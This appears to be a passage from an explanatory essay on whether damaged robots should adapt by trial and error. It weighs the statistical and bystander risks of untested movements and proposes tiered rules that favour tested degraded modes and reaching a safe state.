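Supporters can also point out that designers will never think of every fault. Cully and colleagues argue that planning for every kind of damage is impractical for complex robots, and that diagnosis can be wrong. A robot with only a fixed list of degraded modes has none designed for a fault that nobody foresaw.

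### The case against

Adapting successfully to every fault in a test doesn't show that the risk from the next fault is low. If adaptation works for all 14 faults in a test and the next fault is a random draw from the same population, the chance that adaptation fails could still be as high as 19% (at 95% confidence). Real faults aren't drawn from that population, because researchers choose faults they can inject easily, such as a joint locked by software. They may leave out faults such as a cracked gear that slips only under load.

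Trial and error is also dangerous near people. The median recovery in Cully and colleagues' experiment took 8 trials, and each was a movement that nobody had tested on the damaged robot. If each trial had a 1 in 100 chance of hitting a bystander, the chance of hitting someone over 8 trials would be about 8%. One of Liu and colleagues' robots walked stably only on its third attempt, and the earlier failures could have hurt a child standing beside it.

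Such failures are more serious in larger robots. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) showed a 68 kg four-legged robot walking on flat ground after one knee lost power. If a robot that heavy collapsed and its centre of mass fell 0.4 m, it would release about 270 J, more than the warehouse robot's kinetic energy at full speed.

Adaptation can also hide a fault. If a controller compensates smoothly for a weakening joint, staff may not notice until the joint fails completely. The correction networks for the Franka arm and the robot hand don't need to identify the fault, so a designer who uses one should add a separate monitor that reports unusual differences between commands and movements.

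### Adapting only to reach a safe state

A compromise is to let the robot adapt only until it reaches a safe state. Gravina and colleagues suggest something close to this when they write that a damaged robot should continue to operate "or at least reach a safe state".

Limiting how long a robot operates after a fault greatly reduces the risk. Suppose a damaged four-legged robot falls once every 10 minutes on average while using an improvised gait. If it needs 5 seconds to lie down, the chance that it falls in that time is about 0.8%. If it works for another hour, it will fall about six times.

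Another option is to let a robot adapt only where it can't hurt anyone, for example if it is a planetary rover or works inside a locked cell. The cell's barrier has to work independently of the damaged robot.

A designer can combine these ideas with degraded modes:

1. If engineers have tested a degraded mode for the fault, the robot uses it within its time limit.
2. If they haven't, but nobody can be hurt, the robot may adapt and continue its task.
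3. If people could be hurt and the robot can stop safely without the failed part, it stops.
4. If it can't stop safely, it adapts only to reach the nearest safe state.

The last rule still relies on untested behaviour, so the designer has to compare it with the alternatives. If nobody is within reach of a damaged humanoid, a controlled collapse is probably better than several improvised steps towards a wall. If someone is standing right in front of it, having the robot step back before it collapses may be worth the risk.

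Under these rules, the warehouse robot should rarely improvise near people, because it can usually stop. A delivery drone over a busy street would need the fourth rule much more often, unless its makers had already tested a landing with a failed rotor.

Engineers can also use adaptation to develop new degraded modes. They could let the software search for a way to walk with a dead knee, freeze the resulting gait, and test it on the real robot behind a barrier. About 300 trials without a fall would support a claim that the robot falls in fewer than 1 in 100 uses. They could then add that gait to the qualified envelope for that fault and the tested conditions.
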